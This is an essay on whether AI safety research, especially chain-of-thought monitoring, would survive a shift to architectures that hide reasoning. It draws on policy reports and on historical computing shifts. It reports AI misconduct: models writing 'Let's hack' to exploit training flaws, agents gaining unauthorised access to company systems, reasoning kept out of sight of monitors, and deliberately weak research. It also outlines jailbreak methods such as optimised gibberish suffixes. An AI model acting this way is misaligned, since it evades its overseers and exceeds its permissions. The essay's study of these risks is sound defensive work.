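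Wentworth's example of lasting research is a theorem that Emmy Noether published in 1918. It shows that each symmetry in the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. For example, total momentum never changes because the laws are the same everywhere. Noether's proof covered only classical physics, but the principle also held in quantum mechanics and helped physicists find its laws.

Wentworth looks for similar principles about abstraction. According to his Telephone Theorem, information passed over a long enough distance either survives almost perfectly or disappears completely. He expects some version of the theorem to hold even if researchers later define information and distance differently. He also studies what agents have in common, whatever they are made of. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) covers his interest in bacteria that find sugar and in financial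 markets. It also covers selection theorems, which concern the kinds of agents that processes such as evolution or training tend to produce.

Byrnes studies the brain. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, which endorses his approach, divides the brain into a part that learns and a mostly hardwired part that gives the learning part its goals and rewards. Byrnes guesses that the human equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code makes people compassionate and inclined to follow norms. He wants to identify those lines and write something similar for an AI, which nobody yet knows how to do. This work doesn't depend on the transformer, but it does depend on reinforcement learning, so it too is a bet on one paradigm. Gauthier proposed no programme of his own, though he accepted that the most philosophical parts of AI safety would carry over.

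The main difficulty with this kind of theory is that it has rarely been tested on working AI systems. Researchers can check whether a monitor catches a model misbehaving, but they have a much harder time telling whether a theory of agency is on the right track. A commenter on *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* observed that groups agree far more easily on whether something works than on what it is. When someone asked Wentworth for examples of his advice working in his own research, another reader could only point to his other essays. Another commenter worried that a field could end up with too many theorists because theory brings more prestige than the experiments it builds on.

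Wentworth answers that people can often tell in advance which work will be worthless, and that the best test is whether the work would still apply in very different circumstances. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, he also urges theorists to look inside the real systems they study, because the internals provide far more data than behaviour does. Byrnes replies that the friendliness of today's models is good evidence about those models but little evidence about systems that learn differently. He adds that he can study brains, which already exist, and doesn't need a scheming AI to experiment on.

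These are good reasons not to rely too heavily on experiments with current models, but they don't show that the theories are right. Physicists could test conservation of momentum in a laboratory. A comparable test of these theories would be to use them to predict something about a new architecture before anyone had examined it.

Natural abstraction comes closest to passing such a test, since the comparison of small transformer and Mamba models found many shared features. But that result counts against Wentworth's pessimism, because if different systems arrive at the same concepts, much of what researchers learn about concepts in today's transformers should help them understand later architectures.

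## The view that developers should avoid architectures that hide reasoning

Hua and Wentworth disagree about how much safety research would survive a shift, but both treat the shift as something researchers have to react to. Another group points out that developers choose which designs to pursue. They argue that if a new architecture would move a model's reasoning out of readable text, the developer should treat that as a serious drawback and may have to abandon the architecture.

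*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) is the best-known statement of this view. The paper has authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and from several groups that test those companies' models.

### Readable reasoning as a lucky accident

Developers train models to reason at length because it improves the answers. Korbak and colleagues argue that this training also happens to help overseers. Because the developer rewards the final answer and mostly leaves the reasoning alone, training puts strong pressure on a model to keep any plan to cheat out of its answer, but much less pressure to keep it out of its chain of thought. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training, and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" after being misled by a malicious web page. An automated monitor can flag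 such passages so that the developer can block the action or investigate.

A model may write out its reasoning because it can't do the task otherwise, or only because it tends to. Architecture mainly affects whether the writing is necessary. An ordinary transformer has to write during long reasoning, but it might stop writing out reasoning when it doesn't need to if it detected monitoring. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the monitors' success so far comes from necessity and how much from tendency. This matters because avoiding new architectures would preserve only the necessity.

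Even when a model has to write out some of its reasoning to complete a task, it might write down the harmless parts of a plan and keep the incriminating part in its activations. Some dangerous actions may also need little reasoning at all. The paper therefore recommends monitoring written reasoning in addition to other protections.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability" lists new architectures as one of several threats to monitoring a model's written reasoning. Heavy reinforcement learning could make the reasoning drift away from legible English. Developers could make the reasoning less useful for monitoring by training it directly, for example to be shorter or less offensive. Training the answers to look good could also affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

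The paper asks fairly little of developers. It recommends that they build tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents that accompany a new model), and take those results into account when deciding what to train and release. According to the paper, a developer "might consider whether to proceed" with an architecture that lacks readable reasoning, and should explain its decision if it releases the model. The paper also accepts that a developer might reasonably give up a little monitorability for a large improvement in alignment.

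An incident in the summer of 2026 strengthened the argument. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentator's essay, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. He thought that latent reasoning would have greatly undermined the investigation. The actions alone would have shown what the agents did, but much less about why.

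### The *Loss of Oversight* report

In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published a broader study, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. The study draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. It concludes that current oversight depends on properties that today's AI systems happen to have and later ones may lack. For example, today's models reason in text, and people can partly interpret their internals.

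The study identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. Each is uncertain, but together they make some loss of oversight likely unless developers act. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which introduces the study, says existing techniques largely work well on current systems. Jordan Taylor, speaking only for himself, called today's oversight "Not great, not terrible" and suggested that overseers may be playing on "easy-mode".

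The study rates each of these pathways for likelihood and severity. "Likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. The highest severity means that the problem would substantially compromise a source of oversight and leave no clear fallback. The executive summary covers only the highest-rated pathways, which include changes in how models remember and learn. The ratings are the team's judgements and don't cover systems far more capable than people.

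Focusing only on the chain of thought makes it easy to miss the worry about memory. AI agents now keep notes and message each other in text. If an agent manages a company's accounts for several months, an investigator who suspects fraud can read its notes from the first week. If the agent instead stored its memories as vectors, or kept changing its weights between sessions, the investigator would first have to decode the vectors or weights. The agent could then carry an intention from one day to the next without anyone reading it, even while reasoning in plain English every day. A policy that protected only the chain of thought would not prevent this.

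The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will become dominant. UK AISI says that if it does, one of the strongest current sources of oversight will disappear. Since May, several developers have adopted looped architectures, but their models still write out their reasoning, so the question remains unsettled.

The experts also disagreed about whether watching a model's actions, and blocking or undoing suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm. If it is enough, architectures that hide reasoning would be much less of a safety problem than Korbak and colleagues fear. Taylor and colleagues call action monitoring a "floor" and consider it insufficient on its own. It works when a harmful action looks harmful, as when an agent deletes a log, but it is much less useful against an agent that deliberately does slightly poor research.

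They advise developers to keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, and to keep logs good enough to reproduce worrying behaviour. They also want developers to say which properties each safety claim depends on and to forecast whether those properties will last. Otherwise, a safety argument written for one model could "silently expire" when the developer builds the next one differently.

### What developers might agree to do

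The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading American developers, has gone slightly further than the 2025 paper. Its short brief, also titled *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommends that, "all else equal", developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps. The preference would last until interpretability methods can provide similar insight, which the brief says they can't yet do.

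That condition weakens the recommendation considerably. Developers adopt a new architecture because it performs better or costs less, so all else is rarely equal. The brief gives one example of a worthwhile sacrifice, which is turning down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. Most people would probably agree. The harder case is a large gain in capability for a small loss of monitorability, repeated with each new model. The brief says other considerations may override its recommendations.

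On 10 September 2026, days after the reports about Astra's design, Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control, made three further requests of AI companies in its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability*.

The first proposal is for companies to report regularly on how much latent reasoning their architectures allow, and for an outside body to check the reports. The suggested measure of this hidden computation is opaque serial depth, which a company could give as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that are never released. Redwood wants prototypes included partly because a company can drop a design more easily early in its development.

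Companies could also report how well their models perform without writing anything down. Redwood would compare the gain in this ability with the gain in overall capability:

$$R=\frac{\text{gain in score without written reasoning}}{\text{gain in overall score}}$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a 10-point overall gain has usually come with a 6-point gain without written reasoning, so $R = 6/10 = 0.6$. If a new architecture raised the overall score by 10 points and the score without written reasoning by 15, $R$ would be $15/10 = 1.5$, and outsiders would have good reason to suspect that the design let the model do much more of its thinking without writing it down.

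Second, Redwood asks companies to share their evidence on how monitorability varies between architectures and training methods, perhaps every six months. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings. Third, Redwood asks each company to publish a policy on architectures that could allow much more latent reasoning. The policy would cover how the company identifies such architectures, what evidence would show that one is harmless, and how the company weighs performance against monitorability. Companies would also disclose roughly how much of their research effort goes into these architectures.

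None of the three requests would forbid an architecture. A company could meet them all while announcing that it puts performance first, but outsiders would know this and could object before the design was in wide use.

### Competition, secrecy and checking

Critics can fairly say that restraint won't last if hidden reasoning works better. A company that held back would bear the whole disadvantage, while much of the benefit of readable models would go to everyone else. *Astra is hard to monitor* therefore doubts that low depth is a "stable equilibrium". John Schulman, then at Thinking Machines Lab, endorsed the 2025 paper, and sixteen months later the company announced a looped model. This doesn't contradict the endorsement, because the model's three passes are far from fully hidden reasoning. But it shows how a company can move toward hidden reasoning without crossing any obvious line.

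One reply is that developers themselves need monitorability. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible development, because the same small amount of misalignment does more damage in a more capable model. The essay adds that irresponsible companies would face this bottleneck too, since few customers want an unreliable system that nobody can check. This argument is plausible for failures that customers notice, but less convincing for rare or well-hidden ones, which are the main reason for reading the chain of thought.

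Jasmine Wang, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, called for several laboratories to commit together to avoiding neuralese. For legal reasons, each laboratory might have to make its own promise. A commitment among American companies would also leave out Chinese developers of looped models, such as SenseTime and Z.ai. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has argued for widely mandated safety standards enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Legal standards would ease the competitive problem more than voluntary ones, at least in the countries that adopted them.

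Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle. Redwood admits that its proposal would mean sharing some intellectual property, but a single figure for depth reveals much less than a design. Competitors might still learn something valuable from it. If a company's reported depth suddenly tripled, they could guess that the company had made some form of recurrence work. But the press revealed Astra's use of recurrent depth anyway.

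A reported figure is of little use if nobody can check it. Redwood proposes checks that don't require the evaluator to see the architecture. The evaluator could interview employees, and employees could report wrongdoing to the evaluator. The company would also publish how it calculates the figure and apply the same method to open-weight models, so outsiders could at least reproduce those results. This might work well against careless or selective reporting, but it depends on employees being willing to contradict their employer. Redwood also acknowledges a gap in the measure. Agents could communicate without text by passing each other their stored keys and values, which would add little to the reported depth.

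The policy writer Dean Ball compared the present situation to arguing online about companies' finances without audited accounts. He wants legislation that would let independent experts examine architectural decisions and report candidly to the government and the public. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also works on AI policy, agreed, but added that these experts would need deep and continuing access and might need large computing budgets.

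### Whether written reasoning is worth the sacrifice

Even if companies could overcome all these difficulties, they might still ask why they should give up a better architecture to protect a safeguard that is failing anyway.

There is now good evidence that chain-of-thought monitorability is weakening for reasons other than architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports on two indirect measures: how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. Some changes in architecture increased what models could do without written reasoning, but so did better pretraining. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. In March 2026,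 it still seemed reassured by how little control models had, judging by the title of its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

The result about pretraining is especially awkward for anyone hoping to solve the problem by avoiding certain architectures. Developers commonly judge a pretrained model by its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens,

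$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lowering this number is a central aim of pretraining. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence that models with lower perplexity can consistently do more without writing their reasoning down. If so, ordinary progress erodes monitorability even when the architecture stays the same. Architectural improvements can then erode it further.

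Training might reverse some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought $C$ for being informative about the model's output $Y$. The underlying quantity is mutual information,

$$I(C;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid C)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning and $H(Y\mid C)$ is what remains afterwards. The method needs no monitor, so it doesn't directly teach the model to fool one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three model organisms whose reasoning had become less monitorable, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three.

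This is encouraging, but it is far from showing that training could make up for a new architecture that hides reasoning. A chain of thought that only stated the answer would also have high mutual information with it, but an overseer couldn't learn from it how the model got there. The method also requires training the chain of thought, which many safety researchers have been trying to avoid.

The argument from fragility is strong against any plan that relies on written reasoning indefinitely, but weaker against trying to keep it for a few more years. A model with limited depth still needs to write out some of its reasoning, however good it gets at thinking silently, whereas unlimited recurrence could remove that need altogether. Avoiding architectures with unlimited recurrence would therefore preserve a part of monitorability that better pretraining erodes more slowly, giving researchers time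 to develop substitutes. Taylor and colleagues judge that these substitutes are not yet mature.

It is unclear how much extra time avoiding these architectures would give safety researchers. *Astra is hard to monitor* estimated in September that, if rising capability alone explains the recent decline in monitorability, chain-of-thought monitoring probably won't last another year without active improvement. If that's right, keeping a less efficient architecture would help only modestly unless work on substitutes for this monitoring went very fast.

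### What developers have promised

OpenAI has done a fair amount of what the 2025 paper asked for on testing. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced tests, and Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released scoring code and most of the datasets in April. The system card for Astra included monitorability results. OpenAI says it still aims not to grade the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, although it has disclosed that it accidentally did so for several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability in those cases. The policy applies to training and does not limit the architecture of OpenAI's models.

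The record on architecture is thinner. The 2025 paper asked developers to explain any decision to release a model whose design made its reasoning unmonitorable. OpenAI says Astra is not such a model. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Greenblatt and Pachocki, who took different positions in the public argument about Astra, had both signed the 2025 paper. Tomek Korbak, joint first author of the 2025 paper, was at OpenAI when Astra came out. He said he would love the leading laboratories to commit to never training a large-scale recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable language model, but this was a personal hope, not company policy.

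The closest thing to a company commitment is OpenAI's statement in Astra's system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment generalises. This would cover degradation caused by architecture as well as by training, but OpenAI doesn't specify the limit there.

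## Earlier shifts in computing and in safety research

A developer can reject an architecture that hides reasoning only if somebody recognises the danger before the design is in wide use. Past shifts give some idea of how much warning to expect and what happens to work done for the old design. Three well-documented cases come from computer hardware. Safety research has also changed its main subject more than once, and some of its methods survived those changes much better than others.

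### Lisp machines

In the 1970s AI researchers wrote many of their programs in Lisp, a language suited to handling symbols and lists. Ordinary computers ran it badly. On the PDP-10, a common research machine, each pointer in a list had 18 bits, so a program could refer to at most $2^{18}=262{,}144$ locations in memory. In 1974 engineers at MIT's AI laboratory started work on a computer designed for Lisp, which stored programs more compactly. *Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, gives the example of a short factorial program that took up 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 on the new machine. Two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., set out to sell such computers in 1980, and Xerox and Texas Instruments later joined them.

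*If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) reports that the market had reached $200 million by 1986 and that Symbolics had 58% of it. The market then collapsed, and Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. Symbolics's product sales fell from $101.6 million in 1986 to $55.6 million in 1988. Texas Instruments dropped its own line in 1991, and Symbolics went bankrupt in 1993.

The cause had been visible for some time. Sun and other companies were selling general-purpose workstations, whose chips got faster and cheaper with each generation, and programmers had worked out how to run Lisp on them. In 1988 a Sun started at $14,000 and a Symbolics machine at $36,000. The Symbolics was still better for Lisp, but the Sun ran it well enough and could run other software too.

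In 1986 Symbolics signed ten-year leases on new offices. Graylin and colleagues think that money from American military research had hidden how few customers there were. Weinreb, a co-founder of the company, puts some of the blame on its culture. In *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, he recalls that staff kept believing their own "dogma" about Lisp hardware as it became less true, and treated doubters as outsiders.

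Software that needed the special hardware lost most of its value, although by 1999 an ordinary DEC Alpha computer could imitate a Symbolics machine at about its original speed. The ideas did much better, and mainstream languages adopted garbage collection, which reclaims memory that a program has finished with. Weinreb, who had built a database for Lisp, left in 1988 to build one for C++. A group at Lisp Machines Inc. that wrote software for controlling industrial processes left in 1986 to found Gensym, which outlived both Lisp machine companies.

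### The end of faster processors

For decades, anyone with a slow program could simply wait for next year's computer. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) estimates that the performance of a single processor grew about 100-fold per decade until around 2004, and only about twofold per decade after that. The reason was heat. A chip's power consumption $P$ depends on its clock speed $f$ and its voltage $V$:

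$$P\propto f\,V^2$$

Doubling a chip's clock speed while cutting its voltage by 30% leaves its power about the same, since $2\times0.7^2\approx1$. Once engineers could no longer lower the voltage, raising the clock speed made chips hotter.

*Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001), by an Intel executive, warned in February 2001 that power would become the limiting factor and suggested putting several processors on one chip. But it also predicted chips of 20 to 30 GHz by 2010. In 2002, according to AnandTech, Intel was still talking about 10 GHz. Clock speeds levelled off at around 3 GHz early in 2003.

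Intel changed course in 2004, cancelling its next processor and bringing its dual-core chips (two processors each) forward by 12 to 18 months, according to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*. Intel's president, Paul Otellini, called the change "a hard right-hand turn" and expected more than half of PCs to have multi-core chips in 2006, CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion* reported.

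Old programs still ran on the new chips, which accepted the same instructions, but the programs stopped getting much faster. To benefit from several processors, a program has to do several things at once, and Sutter (2004) wrote in *The Free Lunch Is Over* that the vast majority of applications did only one thing at a time. He thought the growth in speed had stopped two years earlier and that most people had only just noticed.

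The lack of preparation is striking because researchers had worked on parallel programming for decades. ACM Queue noted that people had long called it the "next big thing", but mainstream programmers had been able to ignore it for 30 years. Berkeley Lab said the move to parallel chips was going ahead without any strategy for writing software for them. In 2011 the National Research Council judged that the necessary research was a decade behind and that converting old code was usually very hard.

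The warning was public, specific and about three years early, and it came from a company that was designing the chips. But programmers had no reason to act on it while the old trend still held. Safety researchers are in a similar position when they hear that the transformer will soon be replaced, which people have been predicting for years.

### GPUs and the hardware lottery

The opposite happened with neural networks, where a change of hardware made old work useful. Most of the algorithms behind deep learning existed by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, the standard way to work out how to adjust each weight. But processors then ran instructions largely one after another and fetched data from memory through a narrow channel. A neural network needs a huge number of simple multiplications, most of which a suitable chip could do at once.

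Engineers designed the GPU for graphics, but around 2004 researchers began publishing work on using GPUs for neural networks. In 2012 a GPU-trained network won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, with an error rate of about 15% against 26% for the runner-up. The same year, Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

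Within a few years, neural networks replaced the hand-designed edge and texture detectors that computer vision had relied on. Anyone following the GPU papers had about eight years' notice. The field kept its datasets and contests, and returned to network designs from the 1980s that most researchers had neglected.

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses this episode as its main example of a research idea that wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers built systems out of explicit rules, which were easy to write in Lisp. Anyone who wanted to build a neural network had to struggle with unsuitable languages and chips.

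Hooker expected the lottery to become harsher for ideas that didn't suit the available chips. Ordinary processors run almost anything fairly well, but newer chips are very good at the multiplications that current networks need and poor at much else. She cites capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. Their unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and on Google's specialised chips. A new chip cost $30–80 million and took two or three years to develop. This made economic sense only if the chip would be used for more than three years, so manufacturers designed for the networks people already used.

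It is hard to tell how much hardware contributed to an idea's failure, as Hooker concedes. Nobody can rerun history with different chips, and capsule networks might have lost anyway. Predictions based on the hardware lottery can also go wrong. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gave diffusion language models as an example of a design that might lose to transformers because it lacked efficient hardware. By the next year, Inception was selling diffusion models, which process many tokens at once and so suit GPUs well.

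The theory is more convincing about what current chips rule out. Older recurrent networks are at a large disadvantage because they can't train in parallel, but state-space models and looped transformers don't have this disadvantage. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) therefore advised language researchers to develop algorithms for new kinds of chip before those chips were widely available, partly to create demand for them.

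### From reinforcement-learning agents to language models

When AI safety was becoming an organised field in the mid-2010s, researchers typically studied agents that learned by trial and error to earn reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, used the example of a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because its reward didn't account for vases. It might cover up a mess instead of cleaning it, or put a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting. Its owners couldn't check everything it did, and habits it had learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

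DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned such worries into eight small games on a grid. The agent received a visible reward $R$, but in some games the researchers scored it on a hidden function $R^*$ that measured what they wanted. In one game, the agent earned reward for tomatoes that looked watered, and it could make them all look watered by putting a bucket over its head. DeepMind tested two learning agents, and neither solved the games satisfactorily.

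Few people then saw language models as the future of the field. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews conducted in 2023 and early 2024 with 17 safety researchers, Daniel Filan recalled that many had expected the first general AI to look like AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Language models quickly became the field's main subject after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so researchers who took GPT-2 as a sign of this shift had three or four years to adapt.

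Most of the problems remained. The gap between $R$ and $R^*$ still appears when a language model earns reward by exploiting a faulty test, as the models that wrote "Let's hack" did. How to oversee work that people can't fully check has become one of the field's central questions.

The solutions carried over less well to language models. Researchers had designed penalties for side effects that measured which states of the world an agent could still reach, such as a room with an intact vase. These penalties work on a grid, where a program can list every state, but nobody can list the states of a company's email system. In 2016 Orseau and Armstrong proved that, under certain conditions, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, doesn't learn to resist interruption. People still worry about AIs that resist being switched off and test language models for it, but the theorem helps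 little because developers don't train these models with Q-learning.

One method made the crossing almost intact. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which they preferred. The researchers fitted a reward function $r$ to the answers, so that the probability of preferring clip $a$ to clip $b$ was

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}$$

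They then trained the robot to maximise $r$, and it learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2 in 2019, to summarising in 2020 and to following instructions in 2022, using the same formula but comparing pairs of written answers instead of clips. The equation doesn't depend on what produced $a$ and $b$, which is probably why it transferred so well from a robot to language models.

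This is the best historical evidence for Hua's view that much of the research will carry over. Byrnes could accept this evidence and still object that the method works well on language models only because pretraining has already made them humanlike. The method's earlier use on the robot doesn't resolve that objection, because a badly performed backflip was harmless.

### From image circuits to transformer circuits

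Interpretability research had to rebuild more of its tools. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI examined a network that classified photographs and traced how its parts combined into what they called circuits. In one circuit, a neuron that detected cars drew on detectors for windows in the upper part of the picture and wheels in the lower part. To find out what a neuron detected, they often generated an image that activated it as strongly as possible.

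*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which Olah and others published at Anthropic in December 2021, asked the same kind of question about small language models. Pictures of neurons were no use here. A program can improve an image by changing each pixel slightly, but there is nothing slightly different from the word "wheel". The Anthropic team instead multiplied a model's weight matrices together. For an attention head, the part of a layer that carries out one attention operation, they computed

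$$W_U\,W_{OV}\,W_E$$

where $W_E$ turns tokens into activations, $W_{OV}$ is what the head does to the activations it reads, and $W_U$ turns the result back into scores for tokens. The product is a table that gives, for every token the head might attend to, its direct effect on the score of every possible next token. With this and a similar table for where each head looks, they found heads that continue repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dursley" has occurred once, such a head raises the chance of "Dursley" after the next "Mrs".

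The mathematics was new and specific to attention, and it applied only to models without the part of a transformer layer that transforms each token separately. The aim of tracing circuits carried over from the image work, as did an unsolved problem. *Zoom In* had described neurons that responded to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and language models had such neurons too. By late 2023 researchers were using sparse autoencoders to deal with this problem, drawing on a technique that neuroscientists had applied to natural images in the 1990s.

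The two circuits papers came out less than two years apart, but by the time of the second, the transformer was four and a half years old and had dominated language modelling for about three. Researchers could have started studying transformers earlier, because GPT-2's weights had been public since 2019.

### From altered images to jailbreaks

In 2013 researchers found that changes too small for people to notice could make a network misclassify a photograph completely. The usual way to state the problem is to look for the small change $\delta$ that makes the network's error $L$ as large as possible:

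$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ is its correct label, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. An attacker can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. Many papers on attacks and defences followed.

The formula fits language models poorly, because an attacker who wants instructions for making a weapon can type anything and doesn't need to keep $\varepsilon$ small. Many jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) use only ordinary persuasion or role-play. Researchers had proved for image networks that no change below a certain size could alter the label, but such guarantees therefore provide little assurance against jailbreaks.

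The attack methods adapted better. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to find promising token swaps in a string of apparent gibberish, tried them, kept the best and repeated the process. Adding the string to a harmful request made open models comply, and it often worked on commercial models that the attackers couldn't inspect. Researchers had already seen attacks made for one image network work on others.

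The most useful rule to survive the shift from image networks to language models was that a defence deserves little trust until somebody who understands it has tried to break it. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences for image networks and defeated six completely and one partly, by designing attacks for each. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) applied the same rule to 12 defences for language models, and its attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Many of the people who had proposed those defences had not followed the rule and had tested them only against fixed lists of old attacks.

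In all three moves, the problems lasted longer than the solutions, and the methods that needed the least knowledge of the system lasted longest. Wentworth arguably predicted this. However, all these systems were neural networks that developers trained by making small adjustments to the weights, and a system that departed from that could break more of the methods.

### What past progress owed to architecture

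The gains AI has made from past changes of architecture are another guide to how likely a shift is. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines improvements in language models from 2012 to 2023 and measures each by how many times more computation the older method would need to perform equally well. Most of the improvements were small. Changes such as better activation functions and normalisation came to less than tenfold in total.

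The exception was the move from the LSTM, the leading recurrent network before 2017, to the transformer. Its advantage grew with scale. If error falls as $C^{-\alpha}$ with computation $C$ for the transformer and more slowly, as $C^{-\beta}$, for the LSTM, then the transformer's advantage at an LSTM budget of $C$ grows roughly as

$$f(C)\propto C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

In the experiments the advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolated to about $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations, a budget in line with the trend for notable models in 2023 but well below the largest, it was 352-fold. All the improvements together came to 3,360-fold. Because such gains multiply, one compares their logarithms:

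$$\frac{\ln 352}{\ln 3360}\approx0.72$$

By this estimate, a single change of architecture accounted for 72% of the progress. Another 16% came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

These figures rest on a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. A slightly different slope would change the multiplier a great deal, though the two biggest items still made up most of the total when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap in slopes by 25%. They acknowledge that few people have tried to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the difference. They didn't test improvements in data, and they left out training models to reason, which others have estimated to give a further tenfold gain.

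If the result is roughly right, architectures improve in rare jumps, with long periods of refinement between them. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may likewise depend on finding fundamentally new architectures. That is possible, but the suggestion is based on only one jump.

An architecture whose advantage grows with scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment, or even do worse than existing ones. A university group with a few GPUs could test the transformer's eventual successor and reasonably dismiss it. The companies with the most computing power would find out first, and they might not tell anyone. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a leading company may keep its algorithmic advances from spreading to the rest of the industry. Google published the transformer in 2017, but the public learned of Astra's recurrent depth from press reports.

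### How soon another shift might come

Simple statistics show how little the record can tell anyone about the odds. Suppose that shifts in the dominant language-model architecture happen at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per year. The chance of at least one in the next five years is

$$1-e^{-5\lambda}$$

There has been one clear case in the 14 years since 2012, which suggests $\lambda=1/14$ and a chance of about 30%. But with only one event, the usual 95% range for that chance is about 1% to 86%. There is also no good reason to think the rate is constant.

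Hindsight also biases the choice of cases. People remember Lisp machines and multicore chips because those shifts happened, and it is now easy to pick out the one engineer who saw them coming. Someone who followed advice in 1975 to prepare for parallel computing would have waited 30 years. The cases differ in kind too, and the collapse of a computer market is a loose analogy for change in a research field. Including the move to post-quantum cryptography, which engineers have had notice of since the 1990s, would make warning times look much longer.

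Experts underestimated language models when AlphaGo was new, and some then underestimated how long the transformer would last. According to an automated summary of a podcast on TubeGraph, one of the transformer's inventors said that in 2018 he would have given it almost no chance of still being in use seven years later. He had expected state-space models to replace it, but developers found that they could build their useful parts into transformers instead. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, seven of the researchers expected the first human-level AI to be much like the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different.

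Sutter's article contains a rule of thumb that may be more useful than any of these forecasts. Sutter thought that revolutions in software come from technologies that have already been in use for years, and that a new technology needs at least seven years before people can rely on it widely. Neural networks on GPUs fit this rule well, as does recurrent depth, which took eight years to get from the Universal Transformer to commercial models. The transformer fits less well because it took over language research within about a year of publication, although attention was by then about three years old. If the rule holds loosely, the next dominant architecture has probably been published already, and safety researchers can choose test cases from a fairly short list.

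Lock-in from existing chips and years of software and know-how should slow any change, and a new architecture has to beat a transformer that thousands of engineers have tuned. General-purpose processors once had the same protection. According to the National Research Council, technically better designs kept losing to them because ordinary chips improved so quickly and ran everyone's existing software. That protection ended when single-processor performance stalled, and the industry changed direction in about two years. By analogy, a new architecture would become likely when extra computation no longer improves transformers enough to be worthwhile.

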